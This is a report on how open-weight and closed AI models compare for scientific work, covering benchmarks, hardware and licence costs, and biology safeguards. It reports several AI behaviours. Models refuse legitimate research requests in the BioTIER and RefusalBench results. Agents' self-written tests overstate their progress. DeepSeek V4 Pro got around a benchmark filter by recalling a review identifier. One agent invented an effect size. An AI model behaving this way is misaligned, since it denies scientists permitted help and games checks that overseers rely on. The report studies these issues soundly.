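GPT-5.5's score rose from 11.9% to 33.3% when Srivastava and colleagues moved it from the shared harness to Codex, its developer's own harness. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5 by 19 points in the shared harness but trailed GPT-5.5's Codex score by two points. GPT-5.5 may have improved partly because the shared harness's limits on time and turns did not apply in Codex. Still, the two comparisons favor different models, so either one alone could mislead readers about how open and closed models compare.

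A different harness could easily change the ranking of the models in the lower half of Terminal-Bench-Science. It probably would not raise Kimi K3's score to Opus 5's, because Opus 5 also had a large lead when both models used the shared harness.

### Conclusions from medical literature

Reviewing medical evidence needs different skills, mainly searching, judging the quality of studies and summarising them faithfully. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, built the benchmark SciConBench from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. In a Cochrane review, reviewers gather the studies on one medical question, assess their quality and state what the studies together support. The agent receives the question, searches the web and writes a paragraph, which the benchmark compares with the reviewers' conclusion.

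To make the comparison, a language model splits both texts into short factual statements. If the review supports a share s of the agent's statements and contradicts a share c, then

precision = s(1 − c).

Recall r is the share of the reviewers' statements that the agent's paragraph covers. With p for precision, the final score is

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

For example, an agent might make ten statements, of which the review supports five and contradicts one. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers three of the reviewers' eight statements, its recall is 0.375 and its F1 is 0.41. The automatic grader agreed with two doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

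With ordinary web tools, the open-weight models GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.469 and 0.445. Of the eight systems in the main test, only OpenAI's o3-deep-research did better, with 0.508. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.382 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.344. However, Ai2's fully open research agent, DR Tulu, had the lowest score of the eight.

The comparison is less favourable to open-weight models than it looks, because GLM 5.2 and V4 Pro date from 2026 and the closed systems they beat date from 2025. An agent with ordinary web tools can also find the Cochrane review itself and copy its conclusion, so Jung and colleagues reran the test with a filter that removed Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. All eight systems scored lower, with o3-deep-research falling from 0.508 to 0.337. The newer open-weight models also gained less from web tools when the filter was on. A recent closed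 model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the filter on, but this cannot fairly be compared with GLM 5.2's score of 0.469 with it off.

Another problem is that newer models may well have seen the test material in training. The main test used 268 reviews published after January 2025 so that none of the original eight systems could have learned them. DeepSeek V4 Pro apparently remembered at least a trace of this material. It recalled a review's identifier, used it to query a public database of papers, and retrieved the answer despite the filter. Jung and colleagues then closed the loophole. Any recent closed model may also have seen the reviews in training.

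The results suggest that good open-weight models now equal or beat most of the previous year's closed systems at this work. They do not show how far these models are from the closed models of late 2026.

None of the systems is reliable enough to replace a reviewer. Among the original eight, 45% to 84% of answers contradicted the review at least once. Some reversed the effect of a treatment or presented very uncertain evidence as firm. In 18 of 20 logs that Jung and colleagues examined closely, the main problem was how the agent combined the evidence, not how it searched. For example, one agent invented an effect size that none of its sources contained. OpenEvidence, a commercial service for clinicians, had access to the Cochrane reviews and scored 0.522, but half of its answers still contradicted the review at least once.

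### Open-ended research

In open-ended work, the agent has to decide what to investigate and how to recognise a good answer. *SciAgentArena*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, tested 18 agents on about 200 biomedical tasks, ranging from fixed analyses to proposing new hypotheses. The agents included Codex, Claude Code and many specialised systems, and each ran on the model that suited it best. None of the general-purpose models was open-weight, so the results show how hard the tasks are but don't measure the gap between open-weight and closed models.

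The agents did well when the steps and criteria were clear, but struggled to improve molecules and algorithms and to produce original ideas. They usually chose popular default methods even when the task called for something else, and they often ran analyses based on invalid scientific premises. Performance was uneven even on clearly specified tasks. The best agent at calculating genetic risk scores got 80%, but the best agent on single-cell data scored only 29.4 out of 100 at finding genes whose activity differed between groups of cells.

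AppSci-Bench provides some evidence that the tests agents write for their own work can overstate their progress. In 65% of builds, the agents soon reached a nearly perfect score on their own tests while still failing many of the real ones. On average, Opus 4.8's score on its own tests rose by 16.9 points per build, while its score on unseen cases rose by 3.2. A scientist who relied on the agent's test scores would have overestimated the improvement about fivefold.

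Kimi K3 does lead one test that involves forming and checking hypotheses. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Agents search a language model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that may correspond to concepts, and write short texts to test which feature fits best. Kimi K3 had the highest overall discovery score of the models tested, including Opus 5. It compared about 32 candidate features on average, against 80 for Opus 5, and rarely resumed searching once it had a promising one. The task is narrower than open-ended research because the agent knows what sort of object it is looking for. Still, the result shows that the leading closed model's advantage on long workflows does not extend to every scientific task.

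### Why the gap changes with the work

Kimi K3 and Opus 5 used the same harness in each test below, so readers can compare the size of the gap between them across rows, though the tests have different scoring rules.

| Test | Work | What counts | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | General command-line tasks | Complete success | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| SciWorkBench | Analysis of experimental data | Points for each part | 47.4 | 57.3 |
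| AppSci-Bench | Building business agents | Worst of three builds | 31.3% | 55.7% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows | Complete success | 7.1% | 30.0% |

The first row comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*. That test is close to saturation, so it is better to compare the odds of success, as CAISI does. By this measure, the gap is still larger on the harder test. Opus 5's odds were 1.3 times those of Kimi K3 on the general tasks and 5.6 times on the scientific workflows.

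The gaps between closed models also widen on harder tasks. Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 points on the harder version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper closed model, scored 78.4% on version 2.1 but only 8.6% on the scientific workflows, much like Kimi K3. The gap therefore seems to widen for any model somewhat below the best, not just open-weight ones.

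Small differences in reliability can produce a gap this large. Suppose a workflow has 20 steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake, so any mistake spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right with probability q completes the workflow with probability q^20. It needs q ≈ 0.94 to match Opus 5's 30.0% and q ≈ 0.88 to match Kimi K3's 7.1%. A test that awarded a point for each correct step would score them about 94% and 88%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents do fix some of their errors, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how two models can be close on SciWorkBench and far apart on Terminal-Bench-Science.

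The same arithmetic suggests that a laboratory could get more from a weaker model by having a scientist check the work after every five steps and letting the agent redo a faulty block once. In this example, the weaker agent would complete the workflow about 35% of the time instead of 7%, and the stronger one about 76% instead of 30%, so the stronger agent's advantage would shrink from roughly fourfold to twofold. However, the checks take a scientist's time and work only where a mistake is visible when it happens.

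## Who can run an open-weight scientific agent, and on what hardware?

Few laboratories own a machine that can run the best open-weight models, because the largest models need servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most scientists who want to use these models will therefore pay a hosting company by the token, much as they would for a closed model. Smaller models run on a desktop computer and can do useful work if the task is narrow or if someone has already planned it in detail.

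### Downloading, hosting and renting

Amazon's customers can download Ergo's weights, run the model on their own hardware, or rent it through Amazon's hosting service Bedrock, as Millward reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). These options differ greatly in cost.

Downloading a model's weights costs almost nothing. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the files for Kimi K3 at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one large drive. The download takes about 35 hours on a 100-megabit connection and two weeks on a 10-megabit one. A laboratory that only downloads the weights can archive or share them, but it cannot use the model.

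To host the model, the laboratory also needs enough fast memory to hold the weights, a program that serves requests, and someone to keep both working. It can buy the machines or rent them by the hour from a cloud company.

Renting from a third-party host requires only an account and a payment method. On the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven companies offering the model through OpenRouter. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosting is already a large business. The host Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The customer depends on the host to set up the model properly and handle the data as promised.

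### How much memory the weights need

A model with N parameters stored at b bits each needs

memory = N × b / 8 bytes.

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and then compress them to 4, a step called quantisation, which usually reduces accuracy slightly. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes for its 2.8 trillion parameters, Ergo needs about 0.55 terabytes for its 1.1 trillion, and a model with 27 billion needs about 13.5 gigabytes. At 16 bits, all three would need four times as much.

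The actual files are larger, at 1,561 gigabytes for K3 and 626 gigabytes for Ergo's 4-bit version, according to *Ergo*, from the software directory TrustList. Both models use a format that adds a shared 8-bit scaling factor to every block of 32 parameters, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per parameter. Developers also tend to keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision, which probably accounts for most of the remaining difference.

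The extra 11% makes K3 too big for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Such a server has 8 × 192 = 1,536 gigabytes of memory, and K3's files are 25 gigabytes larger than that. By the simple formula, K3 would fit with room to spare. The cloud company Spheron warns that such a server cannot load the model.

A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The software stores intermediate results for every token already processed so that it does not have to recompute them for each new one. These results take up more memory as conversations get longer and the number of users grows. Agents have long conversations because each tool result adds to the text. vLLM's serving guide *Kimi-K3* (2026) estimated that K3 needs at least 1,680 gigabytes, a fifth more than the simple formula gives.

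### Why the idle parameters still need memory

Kimi K3 and Ergo are mixture-of-experts models, which means that most of their parameters are in groups called experts, and a router selects which experts to use for each token. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, for any one token. Because the selection can change with each token, a computer that held only that 5% in memory would often have to load other experts from disk.

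The trouble is that the next token usually needs different experts. K3 picks 16 experts out of 896 for each token. If the picks were independent and evenly spread, the chance that a given expert stayed idle through 256 tokens would be

(1 − 16/896)^256 ≈ 1%.

Generating a single long paragraph would use nearly all of the model's experts. In practice, routers favour some experts over others, but nobody can predict which ones an answer will need.

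Loading experts from disk as they are needed is far too slow for an agent. The parameters Ergo uses for one token take up about 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token could take around four seconds, and a 1,000-token answer could take more than an hour. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would help, but not enough for a task that uses millions of tokens.

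The design does save computation, since Ergo needs only about as much arithmetic per token as a model with 55 billion parameters. This helps a host with many customers charge low prices. A small laboratory gains less, because it must buy enough memory to hold the whole model, and that memory sits idle most of the day.

### What the hardware costs

*Evaluating open LLMs for agentic analysis orchestration in a typical biomedical lab* (Nekrutenko, 2026) gives US street prices for May 2026, when a memory shortage had pushed some consumer cards and high-memory Macs 30–75% above their launch prices. The table combines these purchase prices with Spheron's listed November rate of $5.52 an hour for renting Nvidia's H200 chip.

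| Model | 4-bit weights by the formula | Actual size | Hardware that can hold it | To buy | To rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 1,561 GB | Two servers with eight H200s each | $700,000–1,000,000 | $88 an hour |
| Amazon Ergo | 550 GB | 626 GB | One server with eight H200s | $350,000–500,000 | $44 an hour |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 13.5 GB | 17 GB | One 24 GB graphics card, used | $700–1,400 | – |

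vLLM's guide lists the pair of H200 servers as a working configuration for K3 and calls for a fast link between them. The entry for Ergo rests on memory alone. TechCrunch noted that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it was unclear how easily others could host it at first, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

These are also minimum configurations. Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serving K3 to many users, according to the cloud company Northflank. Another cloud company, Hyperstack, got K3 running in July on 32 older H100 chips, and it rents out all 32 for $64 an hour. With its full million-token context window, the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Hyperstack has a commercial interest in renting out the chips, but its account shows that a research group could try K3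 for an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

Running the 32 chips all year at $64 an hour would cost about $46,000 a month. Amazon measured an average cost of $1.58 per task when Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, worked on a set of software problems. For $46,000, a laboratory could pay to have about 29,000 such tasks done elsewhere, or nearly 1,000 a day. Each task took about 22 minutes, so the cluster would have to work on 15 at once, day and night, to break even. A large institute might have that much work, but a single laboratory almost certainly would not.

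### What the licences allow

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 will rarely restrict scientists. It is free and lets anyone use, modify and fine-tune the model and sell copies of it, with special conditions for big companies. A business that gives outsiders access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if the business and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

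The licence exempts purely internal use from both conditions, defining it as use that does not make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. A laboratory that publishes K3's outputs in a paper may fall outside the exemption, but this matters only if it also meets one of the thresholds. A large university that hosts K3 for researchers elsewhere probably has revenue above $20 million, so it would need to decide whether its service counts as a business and whether any of the use is commercial.

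For everyone else, the main effect is on which companies can rent them the model. A writer for the newsletter Interconnected called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore influence whether most large hosts offer K3, even though it gave the weights away. If it refused to renew its agreements with them, scientists who rent K3 would lose much of the choice of hosts that usually distinguishes an open-weight model from a closed one.

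Other licences vary widely. Nekrutenko's survey of model families lists Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek V4 under the MIT licence, both of which permit almost any use. Meta's licence for Llama 4 excludes users in the European Union. Cohere allows only non-commercial use of Command A, so a university group could build a method on it, but the group's spin-off company could not legally sell that method.

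### A large model plans and a small one carries out the plan

Nekrutenko, a biologist at Penn State University, tested whether a laboratory could pay for an expensive model once and use a free one afterwards. The task was variant calling, or finding the positions where a sample's DNA differs from a reference sequence. He used four small sets of mitochondrial DNA reads, from the blood and cheek cells of a mother and child. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plans of varying detail, and six open-weight models had to turn each plan into a working script. The open-weight models ran on a desktop computer with a 16-gigabyte gaming graphics card.

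Nekrutenko scored each script by the overlap between the set A of variants it found and the set B of correct ones,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A script that finds two of three true variants and adds a false one scores 2/4 = 0.5. A variant counted as correct only if the script also reported nearly the right frequency for it in the sample. Every model tried each plan three times.

The models' scores depended almost entirely on how detailed the plan was. All six scored zero with no plan, or with one that gave only the order in which to use the tools. When the plan named the tools and their main settings, only Qwen3.6 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded every time. Adding the exact command for just the variant-calling program brought two more models to a perfect score. With exact commands for every step, five of the six averaged 1.000, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.67.

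In a second experiment, Nekrutenko deliberately made the tools fail, for example by returning an error on the first call or an empty file with no warning. Qwen and Opus each wrote scripts for 36 such cases. With the ordinary detailed plan, each model's scripts recovered in 15 cases, passed bad data along in six and crashed in 15. With a plan that included instructions for handling errors, each model's scripts recovered in 21 cases and skipped the bad sample and logged the problem in the other 15. The two models' results matched mostly because they followed the same plan.

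This work can easily be done on computers that fit on a laboratory bench. Qwen got perfect scores on all five machines that Nekrutenko tried, but its speed varied. It took a median of 29 seconds to write the script on a pair of older workstation cards and 105 seconds on a small Nvidia computer that costs under $2,000. On a gaming card it took five minutes, because the 17-gigabyte model did not quite fit in the card's memory. On a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, one attempt took 72 minutes while other programs were using some of that memory.

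Nekrutenko estimates that a laboratory with hundreds or thousands of samples a year could cut its spending on models about a hundredfold. The estimate holds only if the laboratory needs a new script each time. If the samples arrive in the same format, it can reuse the first working script without calling a model again. Two cheaper closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, also handled the failures about as well as Opus, so a laboratory could get much of the saving without open weights.

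The study covers one short workflow on a genome of only 16,600 letters, and the open-weight models could not complete it unaided. The results support using a desktop model for routine steps that an expert or a stronger model has already written out. The plans are plain text, so a laboratory can save them and reuse them later with a better small model.

### Training a small model for one kind of work

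Fine-tuning can teach a small model to do some of the planning. *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained SciDisco-14B to test hypotheses against datasets. The model has 14 billion parameters, so its weights would take about 7 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, small enough to fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

The team, from Shanghai AI Lab, turned open scientific datasets into practice tasks. Each task has a hypothesis, the data and a hidden map of the steps a sound analysis must complete, including which steps have to come first. The model began by imitating worked examples in which every step had passed an automatic check. It then attempted tasks on its own. An attempt at a task with N required steps earned

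1 / (N + 1)

for each step it newly completed, and the same amount for submitting valid findings at the end.

Suppose an agent must inspect the data, fit a model, check its assumptions and test whether the result is robust. A reward for the final answer alone could not distinguish a careful analysis from a lucky guess, so each of these four steps earns 0.2, as does the final submission. The training program runs several attempts and compares them turn by turn. If two of eight attempts complete a step on their third turn, the average reward for that turn is 0.05. The program then makes the third-turn actions in those two attempts more likely, in proportion to 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, and those in the other six slightly less likely.

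SciDisco-14B scored 35.2% on DiscoveryBench, which tests whether an agent can reach the right finding from a dataset, compared with 26.9% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini is a weak baseline because it was a cheap model when OpenAI released it in 2025, and much stronger closed models have come out since. SciDisco-14B was also trained on this kind of problem, and it still failed almost two-thirds of the time. Still, the result suggests that a small model with the right training can beat a large developer's general model at a narrow scientific task.

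### Searching for papers on a local machine

For some uses, a laboratory needs plenty of memory more than speed. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut, 2026) tested eight open-weight models as search assistants for a small research team at the French institute Inria. Each model used the same web-search tool to look for 70 papers from seven online archives. For every paper, the model received a basic description in everyday terms, an intermediate one with some technical vocabulary, and an expert one with many distinctive details.

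The models found the right paper for 6.2% of the basic descriptions, 27.5% of the intermediate ones and 48.2% of the expert ones. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded on 39.0% of all descriptions and 68.6% of the expert ones. These assistants can help a specialist recover a half-remembered paper, but they are of little use to a newcomer who doesn't know the field's terms. The study included no closed models, so its results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from running a model locally.

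Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut also compared an Apple Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory to a server with two 40-gigabyte Nvidia A100 cards. Six of the models fitted on both machines. With an input of 128,000 tokens, the length of a short book, the fastest model took 19 seconds on the A100s and about 65 seconds on the Mac. Reading the input took nearly all of that time. The two largest models ran only on the Mac. One of them was Qwen3.5-122B, which by the formula needs just 61 of the server's 80 gigabytes, so it is sensible to buy well over the minimum memory.

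The team chose the Mac for its own assistant and estimated that it would cost €7,000–8,000, compared with €22,000–26,000 for the two A100 cards alone. The Mac estimate looks low, given Nekrutenko's May price of about $9,500 for a version with half the memory. One Mac also suits only a few people, since long requests from several users would queue. Drafts and data stay on the machine, but search queries still go out to the web.

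### What a completed task costs

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Hosts charge by the token, so the cost of finished scientific work also depends on how many tokens each model uses and how often it succeeds.

If every attempt costs c and has the same probability p of succeeding, a success costs c/p on average. The table applies this formula to two sets of published results. Terminal-Bench gives total costs for the three older closed models on the scientific workflows, and the calculation assumes that these totals cover all 210 runs.

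| Test | Model | Weights | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's private coding test | Ergo | Open | $1.41 | 65.4% | $2.16 |
| Amazon's private coding test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $1.58 | 58.6% | $2.70 |
| Amazon's private coding test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | about $14 | 85.3% | about $17 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Probably open | $1.84 | 15.7% | $12 |
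| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $23 | 63.3% | $37 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $20 | 22.4% | $89 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Opus 5 | Closed | $33 | 30.0% | $111 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $68 | 21.4% | $316 |

The coding figure for Opus 5.5 comes from The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), which reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5. Amazon ran the coding test itself and has an interest in the result.

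On these numbers the open-weight models look like bargains, but someone has to check each attempt. If a check costs v, the average cost of a usable result becomes

(c + v) / p.

Counting a scientist's time raises the cost of a model that fails often, because every failure takes up some of that time. On the coding test, Ergo and Opus 5.5 cost the same overall when a check costs about $40. On the scientific workflows, where the gap in reliability is much wider, V4.1 Flash is no longer cheaper than Opus 5.5 once a check costs more than about $5. A few minutes of a scientist's time costs more than that in most rich countries.

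The formula is also too kind to weak models, since some tasks are simply beyond a given model however often it tries.

These prices will soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Mozilla found that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-level model fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The slower fall is not surprising, because Mozilla tracked the list price per token at a fixed level of ability that is now modest. At these rates, a task that costs $1.58 today would cost between 12 and 53 cents in a year.

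Rapid price falls are a reason to be wary of buying a large server. Newer models can do more on the same chips, which benefits the server's owner too, but the owner has already paid the old price for those chips.

### Who gains in practice

Large institutes gain the most from the biggest models because they can spread the cost of two servers over many research groups, keep sensitive data on site and fine-tune a model for their own instruments. They also get the strongest open-weight agents. In Amazon's tests on Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 35.7% of runs and Ergo in 21.3%, compared with 61.2% for Opus 5.5.

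To run an open model, an institute needs engineers who can keep its servers running as well as the money to buy them. In Mozilla's survey, developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies did better than small ones with closed models but not with open ones, and Mozilla blames a lack of good tools rather than budget.

Small laboratories in rich countries gain less. For about $2,000, they can run a 27-billion-parameter model privately and without usage limits, which is enough for well-specified routine analysis. If each call to a closed model costs ten cents to a dollar, the machine pays for itself after 2,000 to 20,000 calls. Mozilla's comparison is a rough guide to how much capability they give up. In September 2026, the best model that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence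 Index, and the best that fits on one server scored ten points below. For harder work, a small laboratory has to rent hardware, and the best closed models will often be the better buy once it includes the cost of its staff's time.

For researchers in poorer countries, cheap rental probably matters more than the right to download. They can use Ergo for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens without importing any hardware. Where salaries are lower, Ergo also remains a better choice than closed models for a wider range of tasks, because checking costs less. The $40 of checking that cancels out Ergo's advantage on the coding test is one hour's work at $40 an hour, but four hours' work at $10 an hour.

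Scientific analysis needs computing power beyond what the model itself uses, and public services can supply some of it. *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* (Galaxy Project, 2026) tested whether eight models could repeat a published study of gene activity in the fungus *Candida auris*. The agents sent the heavy processing to Galaxy's free public server, and six of them reproduced the main result. A scientist with a laptop and a rented model could work the same way.

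Small models that run on a local device are also useful where connections are poor, because they can work offline. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model stored on the phone. That model only recognises plant diseases and is far simpler than a scientific agent, but a 17-gigabyte language model on a $2,000 computer could also work offline. Downloading it would take about four hours at 10 megabits a second.

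There is little direct evidence about scientists in poorer countries. Mozilla surveyed developers rather than researchers, and its regional breakdown has no row for Africa. Similar shares of developers in South Asia (28%) and North America (26%) named high computing costs as an obstacle. Developers in South Asia were more likely to complain of a lack of specialised support (31%, compared with 16% in North America) and less likely to report no major challenges (5%, compared with 21%).

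## What conditions do closed providers place on scientific use?

A scientist who uses a closed model accepts its developer's filters, contract terms, regional limits and prices, and the developer can change any of them during a study. Biologists face the strictest conditions, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Many pay for a leading model but get a weaker one for their research, unless their institution passes a vetting process.

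### Requests that go to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, another model usually answered users' biology questions. The service automatically passed riskier requests about biology, chemistry, hacking or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a copy of it) to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first, which let it offer the model for other work while it refined the filter.

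The filter is a classifier, a smaller AI model that checks requests and answers against a set of written rules. It blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use ones and, as a safety margin, some that are very likely harmless. Legitimate research can be hard to distinguish from harmful requests. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a request for help with the early work could have looked like a question about poisons.

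In August Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms, test results and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later that month, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models.

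It is hard to measure how much a biologist loses because of the fallback. Opus 5 solved 30.0% of runs on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5 solved 21.4%, but Fable 5's score may include biology tasks that a weaker model answered. According to Anthropic's support page, Opus 5 performs worse than Fable 5 on long tasks that could lead to new discoveries, which is why Anthropic does not apply the same fallback to Opus 5.

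Fallbacks affect agents more than chats, because an agent sends many requests. If the filter flags a share f of requests independently, the chance that at least one of n requests goes to the weaker model is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 2%, an agent that makes 50 requests has a 64% chance of at least one fallback. Cutting f by 85%, to 0.3%, lowers that chance to 14%. These figures assume that flags are independent. Real flags are not, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each request, so one passage about a toxin could trigger the filter repeatedly.

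### How often models refuse biology questions

The biosecurity research organisation SecureBio built a benchmark that counts two kinds of mistake, answering a dangerous question and refusing a harmless one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts.

A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public. Of these, 249 ask for the most dangerous information, such as how to evade checks on DNA orders. The other 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should always answer them. Sixty of these are close to the boundary, including one about how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection. The rest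 cover ordinary biology, such as why an experiment recovered no DNA.

Each model received every prompt ten times, without tools or follow-up questions. A block by the developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models decided by majority vote whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. The table gives error rates from each model's first run.

| Model | Weights | High-risk prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
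|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5.1% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 19.8% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 32.8% | about 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 54.5% | about 2% or less |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 52.9% | about 2% or less |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 66.6% | about 2% or less |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | over 70% | 2–5% |
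| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 94.4% | about 2% or less |

Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the high-risk prompts, while eight Claude models refused more than 90%. But much of this difference comes from each developer's choices about training and filtering. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% of the high-risk prompts, and its small closed model GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9–12%, far fewer than the open-weight GLM 5.2. Whether the weights are open matters more after release, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

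The eight most cautious Claude models each also refused more than a tenth of the harmless prompts, mostly those near the boundary. At launch, Fable 5's fallback was one of these models, Opus 4.8, so a biologist whose question was sent to it could still get a refusal. A model can refuse more high-risk prompts without refusing many more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the high-risk prompts, up from 45.5%, and its score on the harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points.

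Wrongful refusals are probably more common for working scientists than BioTIER's results suggest. The benchmark counts a refusal of any of its 149 dual-use prompts as correct, though a virologist may need the answer. Its harmless prompts also tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its high-risk ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), which used prompts written as legitimate research requests, found that three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these legitimate requests and 51.9% of borderline ones, but hardly any of BioTIER's harmless prompts. The two tests differ in prompts and scoring, so neither gives a general refusal rate, but scientists' detailed practical requests are likely to be refused more often than students' textbook questions.

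SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strict closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. DeepSeek V3.1, one such model, answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts. BioTIER did not measure whether the answers were accurate or useful, so 379 is an upper limit on the number that could help a malicious user.

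### Trusted access for biologists

Marshall and colleagues recommend answering dual-use questions from verified scientists, under their institutions' oversight, while refusing the most dangerous questions from almost everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted access schemes that work broadly like this.

OpenAI has one access scheme for its general models, which it describes in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and another for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. The second scheme has two tiers, Discovery and Research, according to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program.

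| Scheme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | Organisations with a verifiable biology research purpose | General models for the biology work described in the application |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with business contracts, and US university labs under a separate plan | A model based on GPT-5.5 for literature, data analysis, code and planning |
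| GPT-Rosalind Research | The same groups, after further review | Versions based on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 for frontier biology |
| Anthropic's verification program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |

Approved users still face some limits. Under an older OpenAI scheme for selected institutions, models can answer dual-use questions in more detail but still block anything linked to weapons. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

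Users' location and institution determine whether and when they get access. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind in April, only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that organisations elsewhere could apply from early June. The model left its preview stage in September. The academic plan still covers only US universities and excludes API access, so a laboratory on the plan cannot build GPT-Rosalind into its own software. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to others at the same university.

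Anthropic's program took longer to open. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it would soon widen access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. It had enrolled the first life scientists by 27 August, 79 days after the launch. The program was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Researchers could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 was released in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

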